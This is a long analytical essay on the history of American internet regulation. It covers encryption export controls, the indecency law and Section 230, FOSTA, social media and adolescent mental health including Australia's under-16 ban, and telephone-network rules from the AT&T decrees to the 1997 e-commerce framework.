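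Logjam, announced in May, did something similar to connections that used Diffie and Hellman's method. It relied on a weakness in the design of the connection, so it could work even against a browser without bugs. The researchers found that 8.4% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number, and after a week of calculation on that number, the team could break an individual connection in about a minute. Browser makers fixed both problems quickly and an attacker had to be able to intercept traffic, so the damage was probably small. Still, these flaws existed because of a rule that the government had abandoned 15 years earlier.

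The controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad so that American agencies could go on reading foreign messages. The institute that estimated the losses also claimed that the controls had "no discernible impact on national security", but an outside think tank could not have known that, because the NSA does not publish what it reads. Bernstein's 95% figure is evidence against that claim. If nearly every secure website connection used breakable encryption, the controls did delay the spread of strong encryption. Strong products were available to anybody who looked for them, but most people use whatever comes with their software.

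That also suggests the controls worked mostly against people who were not trying hard to hide. A careful spy could install PGP in 1991, but a careless official or a small company abroad probably would not. The gain in intelligence may have been large, but without the NSA's records there is no way to weigh it against the harm the controls did.

It is also unclear how far the warning about encryption came true. A panel of well-known researchers reported in 1994 that communications intelligence was better than ever despite progress in cryptography. Strong encryption spread after 2000, and the FBI still complains that it cannot read criminals' messages. But documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had found other ways around encryption, including help from companies.

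### Who gained

Some of the industry's largest companies, including IBM, Microsoft, Apple and Hewlett-Packard, lobbied against the encryption limits. Under Sinofsky's theory, such firms would have welcomed a rule that smaller rivals could not afford to meet. They could afford to make two versions of a product more easily than a start-up could, but they also had the most foreign customers to lose. An export limit reduces every domestic firm's foreign sales, and a large exporter gains more from ending it than from the trouble it causes smaller competitors at home.

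RSA Data Security, the company that sold RSA, gained something from the controls. In the 1990s the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association to give special export treatment to two of the company's 40-bit methods, RC2 and RC4. This gave American software firms that wanted an easy licence a reason to use them. Bernstein presumes that the NSA was glad to strengthen the market position of products it could break. RSA Data Security still joined the campaign against Clipper, so a firm can profit from one part of a control and oppose another.

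Foreign firms gained some business by selling strong encryption to customers whom American firms could not serve, but nobody seems to have measured how much. There is little sign that these firms benefited for long. American companies went on to dominate browsers, online payments and the web generally, probably because the limits ended while those markets were still young.

### Was the end of the controls a victory?

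In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024), Meredith Whittaker, who runs the non-profit messaging service Signal, disputes the usual story that privacy won. She argues that the result was to "trade privacy for encryption" and to help create mass corporate surveillance. Businesses needed encryption so that people would trust them with card numbers. Once they had it, they decided where to use it. SSL, which protects customers' data from thieves but not from the business receiving it, spread quickly. Large email providers did not build PGP, which hides messages from the provider too, into their ordinary services. The government put no limits on the personal data that companies collected, and it could then get much of that data from them.

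Whittaker also makes the stronger claim that online commerce and corporate databases could not have grown as they did if the controls had stayed. Bernstein, who had spent years fighting the controls in court, replied that the dates don't fit. Amazon's revenue grew from $15.75 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the export limits were in force and most secure connections used weak keys. People shopped at Amazon because it was convenient, and online commerce has since survived far worse security failures than 512-bit RSA. Corporate databases are older than online commerce. By the 1960s, credit bureaus and marketing firms were compiling the files on millions of people that worried the American committee in 1973.

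Bernstein has the better evidence on that claim. Whittaker does not explain in her talk how weaker encryption would have kept companies from collecting data, and it would have made the data easier to steal. Bernstein also shows that the campaigners knew companies could threaten privacy. In a 1993 manifesto, they warned people not to expect governments or corporations to give them privacy.

His reply does not refute Whittaker's main point, however. Encryption protects a message on its way to a company, but it does not limit what the company does with the message afterwards. Ending the controls removed an obstacle to privacy, but it did not create any of the rules on private record-keeping that the 1973 committee had proposed and Congress had left out. Keeping the controls would not have created them either.

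## Indecency laws and legal immunity for websites

The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to let children see "indecent" material on the internet. The Supreme Court struck down that rule in 1997, but Section 230 of the act, which nobody had challenged, stayed in force. Section 230 is the main source of legal immunity for websites in the United States, and it generally prevents people from suing an online service over what its users post. The act therefore combined a precautionary rule with a deliberate decision to leave companies alone.

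### The alarm of 1995

In June 1995 a law journal published a study of computer pornography by Marty Rimm, an engineering student at Carnegie Mellon University, and Time magazine put the subject on its cover. Rimm's headline number was 917,410 pictures, descriptions, stories and film clips. Almost all of them came from about a hundred "adult" bulletin boards rather than the internet. These boards were private computers that customers dialled by telephone and usually paid to use, and most didn't offer internet access at the time.

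Rimm had download counts for 68 boards, whose customers had downloaded 450,620 files 6.4 million times. The team looked at about 10,000 pictures and used a program with a dictionary of 3,823 words to categorize the rest by the sellers' written descriptions. This was a reasonable way to learn what pornographers' customers bought, but it couldn't show what a child might come across on the internet. Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, compared it to judging all print by the adult bookshops in Times Square.

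Rimm also studied Usenet, a collection of discussion groups that, unlike the bulletin boards, was carried on the internet. According to The Spokesman-Review, he found that more than 80% of the images in the groups he surveyed were pornographic. ClariNews (1995) reported that Senator Charles Grassley then told the Senate that "83.5 percent of the 900,000 images reviewed" were pornographic and that all of them were on the internet. Grassley had combined the percentage from Usenet with the total number of images from the bulletin boards.

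Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak of Vanderbilt University put pornography's share of internet traffic at less than half of one percent, according to EFF. Time had printed the figures for a similar estimate but had not multiplied them. Pornographic image files made up 3% of Usenet messages, and Usenet made up 11.5% of internet traffic, which gives about 0.35%. But the 3% counts messages, and a picture takes up far more space than a typed message. By volume, Rimm's study attributed 22% of Usenet to groups that carried pornographic pictures, or 2.5% of all traffic on the internet's main backbone. Wordyard (1995), which was critical of Time, found Rimm's argument about file sizes persuasive. On either measure, pornography was a small share of internet traffic.

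Hoffman had told Time's writer about her doubts before the story ran, but the article did not mention them, according to EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*. Three weeks later Time reported on the "flame war" its cover had started. Hoffman blamed the cover for Grassley's speech, and Christensen reports that Grassley used the study to justify his own bill. But the Senate had already voted 84 to 16 for an indecency amendment in mid-June, before the cover appeared, so the study added numbers to existing alarm. The study's conclusion was less helpful to legislators, because it found no simple practical way to keep minors away from computer pornography.

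### What the indecency rules required

The act made it a crime to knowingly send an obscene or indecent message to someone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual or excretory material online where a minor could see it. Each violation could bring two years in prison. A website had a defence if it took effective steps to keep minors out, or asked visitors for a verified credit card or an adult identification number.

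The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on behalf of about fifty groups. Three federal judges blocked enforcement in June 1996. The University of Oregon's *ACLU v. Reno* (1996) reproduces their ruling. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling a year later in *Reno v. ACLU*. Seven justices joined the main opinion, and the other two agreed with most of the result.

The act did not define "indecent". In the edited opinion in Teaching American History's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, the Court asked whether a speaker could be sure that a serious discussion of birth control or prison rape was legal. The word "knowingly" offered little protection. In a chat group of a hundred people, at least one was probably a minor, so an adult who wanted to be safe would have to speak to everyone as if they were children. Anyone who disliked a discussion could also shut it down by announcing that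 their 17-year-old was present.

The trial court found no way to check ages in email, newsgroups or chat rooms. A website could ask for a credit card, but card companies would verify one only as part of a sale or through a paid agency. The court concluded that the cost of these checks would force many non-commercial sites to close, according to a copy of the opinion posted by the law firm Lexing (2014). A volunteer group offering safer-sex advice on its site, for example, would have had to pay to check each visitor without earning any money from them.

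Commercial pornographers already gave paying customers passwords, so they could comply more easily than the museums and health charities that had no reason to charge. No pornographer appears to have asked for the law, but it could have given established adult sites an advantage over free ones.

The Court also doubted that the rule would work as well as filtering software installed by parents, which the trial judges expected to be widely available soon. Congress had held no hearings on the act's special problems. According to the ACLU's *Supreme Court Decision Striking Down the CDA* (1997), only about 60% of the computers that stored and relayed internet material were in the United States, so American prosecutors could not easily reach much of the material. The government's last argument was that indecency was driving people off the internet. The justices replied that 40 million people were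 using it and that the number was expected to reach 200 million by 1999.

Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act, which applied only to commercial websites and to material harmful to minors. Judges blocked that law too, and it never took effect. One reason, according to Internet Library, was that having to provide a credit card or access code might deter adults entitled to read the page.

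### The origins of Section 230

Section 230 was a response to two court decisions about defamation. In 1991 a federal judge ruled that CompuServe, an online service, was not liable for a newsletter on its system, because it had not reviewed the contents and was more like a bookshop than a newspaper. In May 1995 a New York judge reached the opposite result for Prodigy, a rival service. An anonymous user had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm had sued for $200 million. Prodigy had content guidelines and software that screened for offensive words, so the judge treated it as a publisher, responsible for everything on its boards. (Stratton Oakmont's president later pleaded guilty to fraud.)

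Together the rulings meant that a service was safer if it moderated nothing. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote an amendment to remove that incentive, and the House passed it 420 to 4 in August 1995. Cox and Wyden presented it as an alternative to the Senate's indecency rule, but Congress put both into the final act.

Under Section 230, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of what others post on it, and it is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply to the service, and it can be liable for its own words.

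Kenneth Zeran's case settled whether a service was still protected if it knew about a harmful post and left it up. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, somebody posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts celebrating the attack, with Zeran's name and telephone number. He had nothing to do with it. At one point he received an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL, which took the message down, but new ones appeared. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 barred his suit against AOL. It reasoned that if each complaint created a risk of liability, a service with millions of messages would delete whatever anyone complained about. Most other courts followed that ruling.

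### Who benefited from the immunity

Section 230 plausibly helped new firms, because the cost of a lawsuit doesn't shrink with the size of the defendant. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, estimated in 2019 that getting a suit dismissed early costs $15,000 to $80,000, and that gathering evidence for trial can raise the bill to $500,000. That is two and a half months of spending for a start-up that spends $200,000 a month. However, in a 2010 study of court decisions, the law professor David Ardia found that more than a third of the claims survived a Section 230 defence, and that courts took almost a year on average to decide.

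Most attempts to measure the economy-wide benefit are weak. A 2017 study paid for by an internet trade group estimated that weakening the protections for online services would eliminate 425,000 American jobs, but it combined Section 230 with copyright protections and had to guess how firms would react. The law professor Anupam Chander argued in 2014 that American law explains much of Silicon Valley's lead over Europe and Asia, but the United States also had more venture capital and a huge single market in one language.

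Copyright allows a better comparison, because Section 230 does not cover it. A 1998 law protects websites from copyright claims only if they remove material after the owner complains and meet other conditions. Two video sites faced large suits under this weaker protection. Veoh, a start-up, won in a federal trial court in 2009 and went bankrupt a few months later. YouTube, which Google had bought in 2006, fought Viacom's billion-dollar claim for seven years and prospered. Two companies are limited evidence, and Veoh had other problems, but the comparison suggests that conditional protection favours firms with money for lawyers. Conditional protection did not, however, stop video sites from starting.

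The immunity also left some serious harms without a remedy. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against Backpage, a classified advertising site, by three women whom traffickers had sold through the site when the women were minors. The women argued that Backpage had designed its site to make trafficking easier. The judges said that any change to the law was up to Congress. In another case, a man's former boyfriend created fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr, and more than a thousand men came to his home and workplace looking for sex. Grindr did not stop the profiles despite repeated complaints, and the courts dismissed most of his claims under Section 230.

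### Narrowing the immunity for sex trafficking

In 2018, Congress responded to the Backpage ruling with a law known as FOSTA. The law made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, and it let states and trafficking victims take legal action against sites in ways that Section 230 had barred. Supporters said it would give law enforcement the tools to go after such sites, while critics warned that it would harm sex workers and free speech, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021). Wyden, by then a senator, predicted that the law would be ineffective and would drive criminals to places the police could not reach.

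The law required a report on its results. That report, GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), found that in three years federal prosecutors had charged one person with the new crime, the operator of a site called CityXGuide. Above the Law's *As Everyone Rushes to Change Section 230* (2021) quotes the report's findings that prosecutors had not sought restitution for victims under the new provision and that no court had awarded civil damages.

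Officials told GAO that FOSTA was new and that older laws on racketeering and money laundering had worked well. Federal agents had seized Backpage five days before the president signed FOSTA. They could do so because Section 230 had never blocked federal criminal charges. According to Reason (2021), five of the six prosecutions of similar sites after FOSTA did not use it.

Filter's *Federal Watchdog* reports that, according to GAO, many operators moved their sites overseas, which prosecutors said made their work harder. Because the seizure and the new law came in the same week, nobody can say how much each contributed to the move. FOSTA had an immediate effect on lawful activity. Craigslist closed its whole personal advertisements section two days after Congress passed the bill, saying it could not risk the rest of its service.

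FOSTA is also the clearest case so far of a large technology firm backing a rule that would cost its rivals more. Facebook endorsed the bill, which many smaller companies opposed. In 2021 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed that large platforms should keep their immunity only if they had adequate systems for finding unlawful material. Facebook already had such a system. He suggested that the standard could vary with platform size, so the proposal may have protected Facebook from competition less than critics claimed.

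### Social media and mental health

The warnings about children have since moved from pornography to social media. In a government survey, the share of American high school students who felt persistently sad or hopeless rose from 28% in 2011 to 42% in 2021, while smartphones and social media became part of everyday life. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media were a main cause of the rise.

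Surveys of individual teenagers show a much weaker connection. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on 355,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. Surveys also can't show whether social media makes people unhappy or unhappy people use it more.

Facebook's early history provided a better test, because the site opened to American colleges one at a time from 2004. In a 2022 paper, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that got Facebook with changes at colleges that didn't have it yet. They reported that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Even a small shift in the average can move many people past a clinical threshold. If 10% of students have symptoms bad enough for a diagnosis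 and symptoms follow a bell curve, a uniform shift of that size would raise the share to about 11.6%.

Experiments in which people stop using social media find effects of similar size or smaller. Before the 2020 election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited about 35,000 American users of Facebook or Instagram. They paid roughly a quarter of the participants to stay off for six weeks and the rest to stay off for only the first week. The six-week group's emotional state improved more than the one-week group's, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. But the participants were adults, and such experiments remove one person at a time from a network that their friends still use. If the harm comes from everyone being online instead of together, only a study that changes a whole community's access, as the college study did, would detect it.

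In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population. This does not rule out harm to some groups. Instagram's own research, which a former employee leaked in 2021, found that the app made body image worse for about a third of the teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies.

### Australia's minimum age

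Australia did not wait for proof before requiring the largest social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. The requirement took effect on 10 December 2025. Companies that do not comply face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalties.

Australia's social media ban for under-16s had modest early results. A study led by the University of Newcastle in Australia compared the habits of 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the ban and three months after it began. More than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). About two-thirds of the participants had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age or supply a photo. Between 15% and 19% said they used a fake account.

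The regulator's own survey found more change in accounts than in use.

| Under-16s in Australia | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

These figures from Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) imply that, if everyone with an account used it, the share using social media without their own account rose from 33.5% to 39.4%. Parents also knew less about what their children were doing, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). A child who watches videos while logged out, or on a friend's account, may lose whatever protections the platform applies to teenagers' accounts.

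The comparison with older teenagers is a little more favourable to the ban. In the Newcastle study, daily use held steady among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, whom the ban does not cover. Use by the younger teenagers might also have risen without the ban, though the study is too small for much confidence. There is little sign that children moved to AI chatbots instead. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in their use.

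The regulator blamed weak age checks and began investigating five platforms. In June the government said it would double the maximum fine, as The Straits Times' *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms* (2026) reports. By December the minister in charge was saying tougher penalties had made companies lock out more teenagers, according to Reuters' *Australia says strong-arming social media firms is starting to work* (2026). These early results measure access, so they don't yet show whether the ban improved anyone's mental health. Britain, France, Spain and other countries are already advancing similar laws.

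### American courts change course

In 2025 the US Supreme Court allowed a kind of age check that it had found too burdensome in the 1990s. Texas requires a commercial website to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, six justices upheld the law. They held that adults have no right to see such material without proving their age, and that Reno had concerned what amounted to a ban on adult speech. They therefore applied a more lenient test, a change noted on the page *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* by FIRE, a free-speech group. The three dissenters wanted to keep the strict test, although they accepted that the Texas law might pass it.

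Age verification has become easier since 1997, but it still costs money. The adult industry told the Texas court that it cost at least $40,000 per 100,000 checks, or 40 cents a visitor. The one-third threshold exempts health charities and museums, which the 1996 act did not exempt. It also exempts large social networks that carry a lot of pornography but far more other material.

The law's effect on minors is uncertain, because some sites comply and others don't. Pornhub blocked visitors from Texas rather than check their ages. A 2025 study by David Lang, Zeve Sanderson and colleagues found that in states with such laws, internet searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48%. Searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, rose by 24%. The search data don't show users' ages, so minors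 may have changed their habits more or less than adults.

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young user's addiction and awarded $6 million, according to Vero Patriot's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. Section 230 did not stop the case because the judge treated it as a claim about the companies' own design choices, such as endless feeds, rather than about what other people had posted. The jury applied ordinary negligence law, as Dickinson recommends. This first such verdict came about twenty years after social media began, and both companies have filed appeals that may still overturn it.

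### How the 1995 warning turned out

The warning was wrong about the internet of 1995 but right about what children would soon see. Janis Wolak, Kimberly Mitchell and David Finkelhor surveyed American internet users aged 10 to 17 in 2005 and found that 42% had seen online pornography in the past year. Two-thirds of those had seen it only when they didn't want to. The trial judges in the Reno case had found that the "odds are slim" of reaching such a site by accident, which was probably true in 1996 but not for long. Researchers still dispute how much harm the exposure does, since they can't ethically run the experiment that would settle it.

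Striking down the 1996 rule was not necessarily a mistake. It would have threatened people who wrote safer-sex pages with prison while leaving foreign pornographers largely untouched. The Texas law shows that a narrower rule was possible, but the cheap age checks it depends on did not exist in 1996.

The indecency rule would also have done nothing about the harms now blamed on social media, because most of what appears in social media feeds isn't indecent. Nobody in 1995 was warning about endless feeds or counts of likes, and Facebook did not exist until 2004. Congress could more reasonably have been expected to address Zeran's problem, in which a company knows that a post is hurting an identifiable person but has no legal reason to act. That harm was already visible when Congress wrote Section 230, and Congress could later have adapted the remedy in its 1998 copyright law, which made protection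 depend on responding to complaints. This would also have let people silence critics with false complaints, as some do under the copyright law, because small websites can rarely afford to find out which complaints are genuine.

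## Telephone rules that opened networks, and the hands-off policy of 1997

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 is mostly about telephone companies, and Section 230 takes up only a few paragraphs of it. In the 1990s Americans who went online from home almost always used an ordinary telephone line, and the federal government had regulated the owners of those lines for decades. The internet therefore did not grow up without regulation, and that regulation helps explain why the owners didn't ban other companies' modems, charge internet providers by the minute, or keep the whole internet access business for themselves.

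AT&T had the power to do all of this. According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), it controlled 85% of the country's local telephone facilities and 98% of its long-distance facilities in 1956. Its subsidiary Western Electric made more than 90% of the telephone equipment.

### Free patents and a closed market

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. It argued that the group shut out rivals by buying only from itself and refusing to license its patents. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, lobbied to keep the company together. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license its existing patents free to almost anyone who asked and stay out of every business except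 telecommunications. A House subcommittee later called the decree "devoid of merit".

The decree freed 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all those in force in the United States. Watzinger and colleagues measured how much other inventors built on them by counting citations, because a new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same year, the same class of technology and as many citations before 1949. Inventors cited the two groups equally often until 1954. The Bell patents were cited more often from 1955, after AT&T had offered to license them as part of a settlement, until around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

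Over five years, inventions by other companies that built on Bell patents rose by 17%. The increase was 32% for start-ups and individual inventors and about 6% for large, old companies. But there was no increase in telephone equipment, the market at issue in the lawsuit, which accounted for 42% of the patents. A rival could now copy a Bell telephone, but AT&T's local companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect anybody else's telephones.

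The free licences did little damage to AT&T's own research, probably because regulators let it earn a set return on its investments whether or not it collected royalties. An ordinary company that had to license its patents for free might cut its research much more, so the 17% may not hold in other industries.

Keeping AT&T out of other businesses had effects that citations don't measure. Bell Laboratories wrote the Unix operating system in 1969, but AT&T couldn't enter the computer business, so it licensed Unix to universities for small fees. In the 1980s the University of California, Berkeley, distributed a version that included the internet's communication rules, which helped spread them across American campuses.

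### Other people's equipment

AT&T's tariff, the terms of service it filed with the FCC, barred customers from attaching any device that the telephone company hadn't supplied. Thomas Carter of Dallas nevertheless sold the Carterfone, a cradle for a telephone handset that linked the call to a two-way radio, so that someone on the telephone could talk to someone in a vehicle. His company sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, while telephone companies warned customers that they faced penalties for using one.

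AT&T defended the ban on safety grounds, saying that a company responsible for the whole network needed absolute control over everything connected to it. The FCC rejected this argument in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968), a decision written by one of its commissioners. AT&T could ban harmful devices and set reasonable technical standards, but it could not ban harmless devices. The commission also noted that AT&T allowed its own connecting devices.

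AT&T then permitted outside equipment, but only through a connecting unit that it supplied. In April 1973 state regulators, working with data from AT&T, published a study of 1,523 problem cases and concluded that customers' own equipment had made telephone service worse, according to History of Computer Communications. Two years later the FCC adopted Part 68, a rule that let manufacturers register devices that met published technical limits. Customers could then plug in those devices without asking AT&T.

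The network kept working as people attached answering machines, fax machines and millions of modems. For equipment that met the standard, AT&T's warning was a false alarm. Nobody found out what would have happened without a standard, so Part 68 may have prevented some damage.

AT&T also had commercial reasons to want control. A Bell engineer developed an answering machine in 1934, and managers kept it secret because they feared that customers would make fewer calls if their conversations might be recorded.

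Without Part 68, going online would more likely have been slow and expensive than impossible. Oxman (1999), an FCC lawyer, argues in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* that the internet would probably have been unable to develop without the rule. That is too strong, because AT&T leased modems of its own. Blevins (2016), a law professor, reports in *The FCC and the “Pre-Internet”* that AT&T's modems cost more than independent ones and didn't work as well.

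### Basic and enhanced services

In 1966, three years before the ARPANET linked its first computers, the FCC asked whether a firm that sold computing over telephone lines was itself a telephone company. If it was, it would have to file its prices and terms with the commission and serve any customer. In 1971 the FCC decided that it wasn't. Many firms already sold data processing, and the commission saw no natural barrier to others entering the market.

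Telephone companies were different because they owned the lines that every data firm needed. They could give their rivals poor service, or use the money from their telephone customers to undercut them. The FCC therefore required all but the smallest telephone companies to sell data processing only through a separate company with its own equipment and officers. The rule was a precaution against what telephone companies might do in a business most of them had not yet entered. The 1956 decree barred AT&T from entering it at all.

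As computers shrank and spread, it became hard to separate communication from computing. In 1980 the FCC adopted a new distinction between "basic" services, which only carried information from one place to another, and "enhanced" services, which did anything more, such as storing or changing it. When a caller left a voicemail, for example, the call was a basic service and the storage was an enhanced one. The FCC regulated basic services but not enhanced ones. Any telephone company that owned lines had to sell basic service to enhanced providers on equal terms, so an internet provider could rent lines from the local telephone company and open for business without anyone's permission.

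Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission’s Computer Inquiries*, concludes that the FCC may not have "invented the Internet" but certainly contributed to its success. Blevins thinks that less famous decisions mattered more. In the 1960s, data firms complained about AT&T's terms of service. AT&T offered no leased lines with speeds between 2,000 and 50,000 bits per second, so customers who needed a speed in that range had to pay for far more capacity than they needed. A call that sent data for a few seconds cost as much as one lasting three minutes, and customers couldn't share a leased line.

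The FCC removed many such restrictions one by one in the 1960s and 1970s. It also let new companies such as MCI compete with AT&T on long-distance lines. Blevins thinks the threat of competition influenced AT&T's behaviour most. In this account, the internet depended on "aggressive regulatory enforcement over many years" rather than a light touch, and the 1980 decision mostly confirmed changes that had already happened.

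The dates support Blevins for the 1970s. The 1980 line probably mattered more in the 1990s, when thousands of small internet providers opened. They had no bargaining power against a telephone company and couldn't have afforded to be regulated like one.

### The charge that internet providers didn't pay

Long-distance companies paid local telephone companies an access charge for every minute of a call, at both ends. In 1983 the FCC exempted providers of enhanced services from this charge by treating them as customers rather than carriers, so they rented ordinary business lines at business rates.

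If the charge had been one cent a minute, a subscriber who spent an hour a day online would have cost the provider $18 a month, when a typical subscription in the late 1990s cost about $20. Providers would have had to charge nearly twice as much or bill by the minute. By 1999, according to Oxman, more than 6,000 American firms offered dial-up access, and over 95% of the population could reach at least four of them with a local call.

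The exemption left others to cover part of the cost. Long-distance callers still paid access charges, which helped keep local telephone service cheap, especially in rural areas. In 1987 the FCC proposed ending the exemption, but it dropped the proposal after computer users protested what they called a modem tax.

The exemption was a decision not to regulate, but it worked only because regulators controlled what the local telephone company charged for a line. A local monopoly free to set its own prices could have added its own charge for internet providers.

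### The breakup of AT&T

Competitors kept complaining that AT&T used its local networks to keep them out. The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies. On 1 January 1984 they became seven independent regional firms. These firms had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms and could buy equipment from anyone.

Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patents by American inventors in 232 narrow fields where AT&T had been active before the lawsuit with those in 6,144 related fields where it had not. Patents in the two groups followed the same trend during the 1970s and then diverged. From 1982 to 1990, AT&T's fields had about 1,065 more patents a year than the comparison predicts, an increase of 19% (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). Firms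 with no earlier patents contributed 37% of the increase.

The FCC's 1980 decision and the arrival of software patents in 1981 could also have increased patenting, but when Watzinger and Schnitzer left out software and data patents, the increase was still 16%. Firms with more competitors may file more patents for the same amount of invention. But research spending at telecommunications companies also rose, from about 4% of sales to 6%, around the time of the breakup.

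Many people feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Laboratories. AT&T and its former subsidiaries did file about 107 fewer patents a year than a "synthetic" AT&T, a weighted average of other companies that matched AT&T's earlier patenting. The shortfall equaled 24% of AT&T's average yearly filings from 1970 to 1981. But AT&T and its former subsidiaries produced more highly cited patents. IBM made up almost half of the synthetic company, and the government dropped its lawsuit against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. IBM may have become bolder just as AT&T was being broken up, which would make AT&T's decline look larger than it was.

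The 1956 decree had given rivals access to AT&T's technology, and the breakup gave them a chance to win its customers as well. Western Electric supplied 92% of the local companies' equipment in 1982 but only 58% in 1986, and the number of firms making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

### IBM and Microsoft

The effects of the two big computer antitrust cases are much harder to measure. The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969, hoping to break it up, and dropped the case 13 years later as without merit. IBM began selling its software separately in the year it was sued. When it built its personal computer, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and let both sell to other companies. People who credit the case say that fear of the government made IBM less controlling. Sceptics reply that IBM was in a hurry and that buying parts let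 it launch the machine in about a year. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't observe what IBM would have done without the lawsuit.

In 1998 the government sued Microsoft, alleging that it used its control of Windows to stifle competition from Netscape's web browser. A judge ordered the company split in two. An appeals court overturned that order in 2001 but agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. The settlement required Microsoft to share technical information with other software makers and barred it from punishing PC manufacturers that installed rival programs.

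Supporters of the case believe it stopped Microsoft from doing to Google what it had done to Netscape. Others point out that Netscape had already lost and that Google ran on the web, which Microsoft didn't control. Bill Gates said in 2019 that without the lawsuit people would be using Microsoft's phone software instead of Google's Android. If he is right, the case helped a newcomer, but he has a reason to blame something other than Microsoft's phones.

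### Long-distance companies ask for a rule

In 1995 an Israeli firm, VocalTec, began selling a program that let people talk to each other over the internet without paying for a long-distance call. In March 1996 America's Carriers Telecommunication Association, which represented more than a hundred small and medium-sized long-distance companies, asked the FCC to order the software makers to stop selling their programs and to declare that the commission had authority over telephone calls on the internet.

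The companies had a fair complaint, because they paid access charges and internet callers did not. They could have asked the FCC to lower the charges for everybody, but their petition would have made newcomers get approval before selling a program. The petitioners were mostly AT&T's smaller competitors, which complicates the usual picture of regulation as a tool of the largest firms. Many of them existed because the government had opened the long-distance business, yet they defended the old rules once newcomers threatened them.

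The FCC asked for comments but never granted the petition. In 1998 it told Congress that a service connecting two ordinary telephones over the internet looked much like a telephone service, but it put off a decision. In 1999 the regional telephone company US West asked the FCC to make such services pay access charges. In 2004 the commission ruled that AT&T owed the charges on ordinary calls it had routed partly over the internet. It also ruled that year that a free service connecting only internet users was exempt from telephone regulation.

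Waiting to regulate did some harm. In early 2005 a teenager in Houston could not reach the emergency number on her family's internet telephone after intruders shot her parents. That May the FCC gave companies 120 days to connect emergency calls if their services linked to the ordinary telephone network. The problem was foreseeable, since emergency operators depend on knowing where a caller is. But once the FCC acted, most of the remedy took months, because the companies could change their systems without replacing a network.

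The long-distance companies were right that internet calling threatened their business. The harm was to them and not to the public, because callers gained from the falling prices.

### What the 1997 policy left alone

President Clinton published the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce on 1 July 1997. The policy statement, which had no legal force of its own, said that private companies should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions. It is the main source of the "light touch" that Senator Cruz praises.

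The Framework opposed new taxes and customs duties on internet commerce, government-imposed technical standards and broadcasting-style controls on content. It relied on companies to regulate themselves on privacy, and said the government would reconsider if that didn't work. It kept the ordinary law of contract and fraud, called for stronger copyright protection, and accepted the existing export controls on encryption, which lasted another two and a half years. It also called for independent telecommunications regulators and fair access to telephone networks for internet providers, to keep network owners from blocking online businesses.

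In October 1998, Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, sponsored by Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who had written Section 230. For three years, it barred states and cities from introducing taxes on internet access or taxing an online sale more heavily than the same sale in a shop. States that already taxed access could continue. Congress renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws cited the act as a model in 2025, but it restricted only taxes, and states could still regulate what internet companies did.

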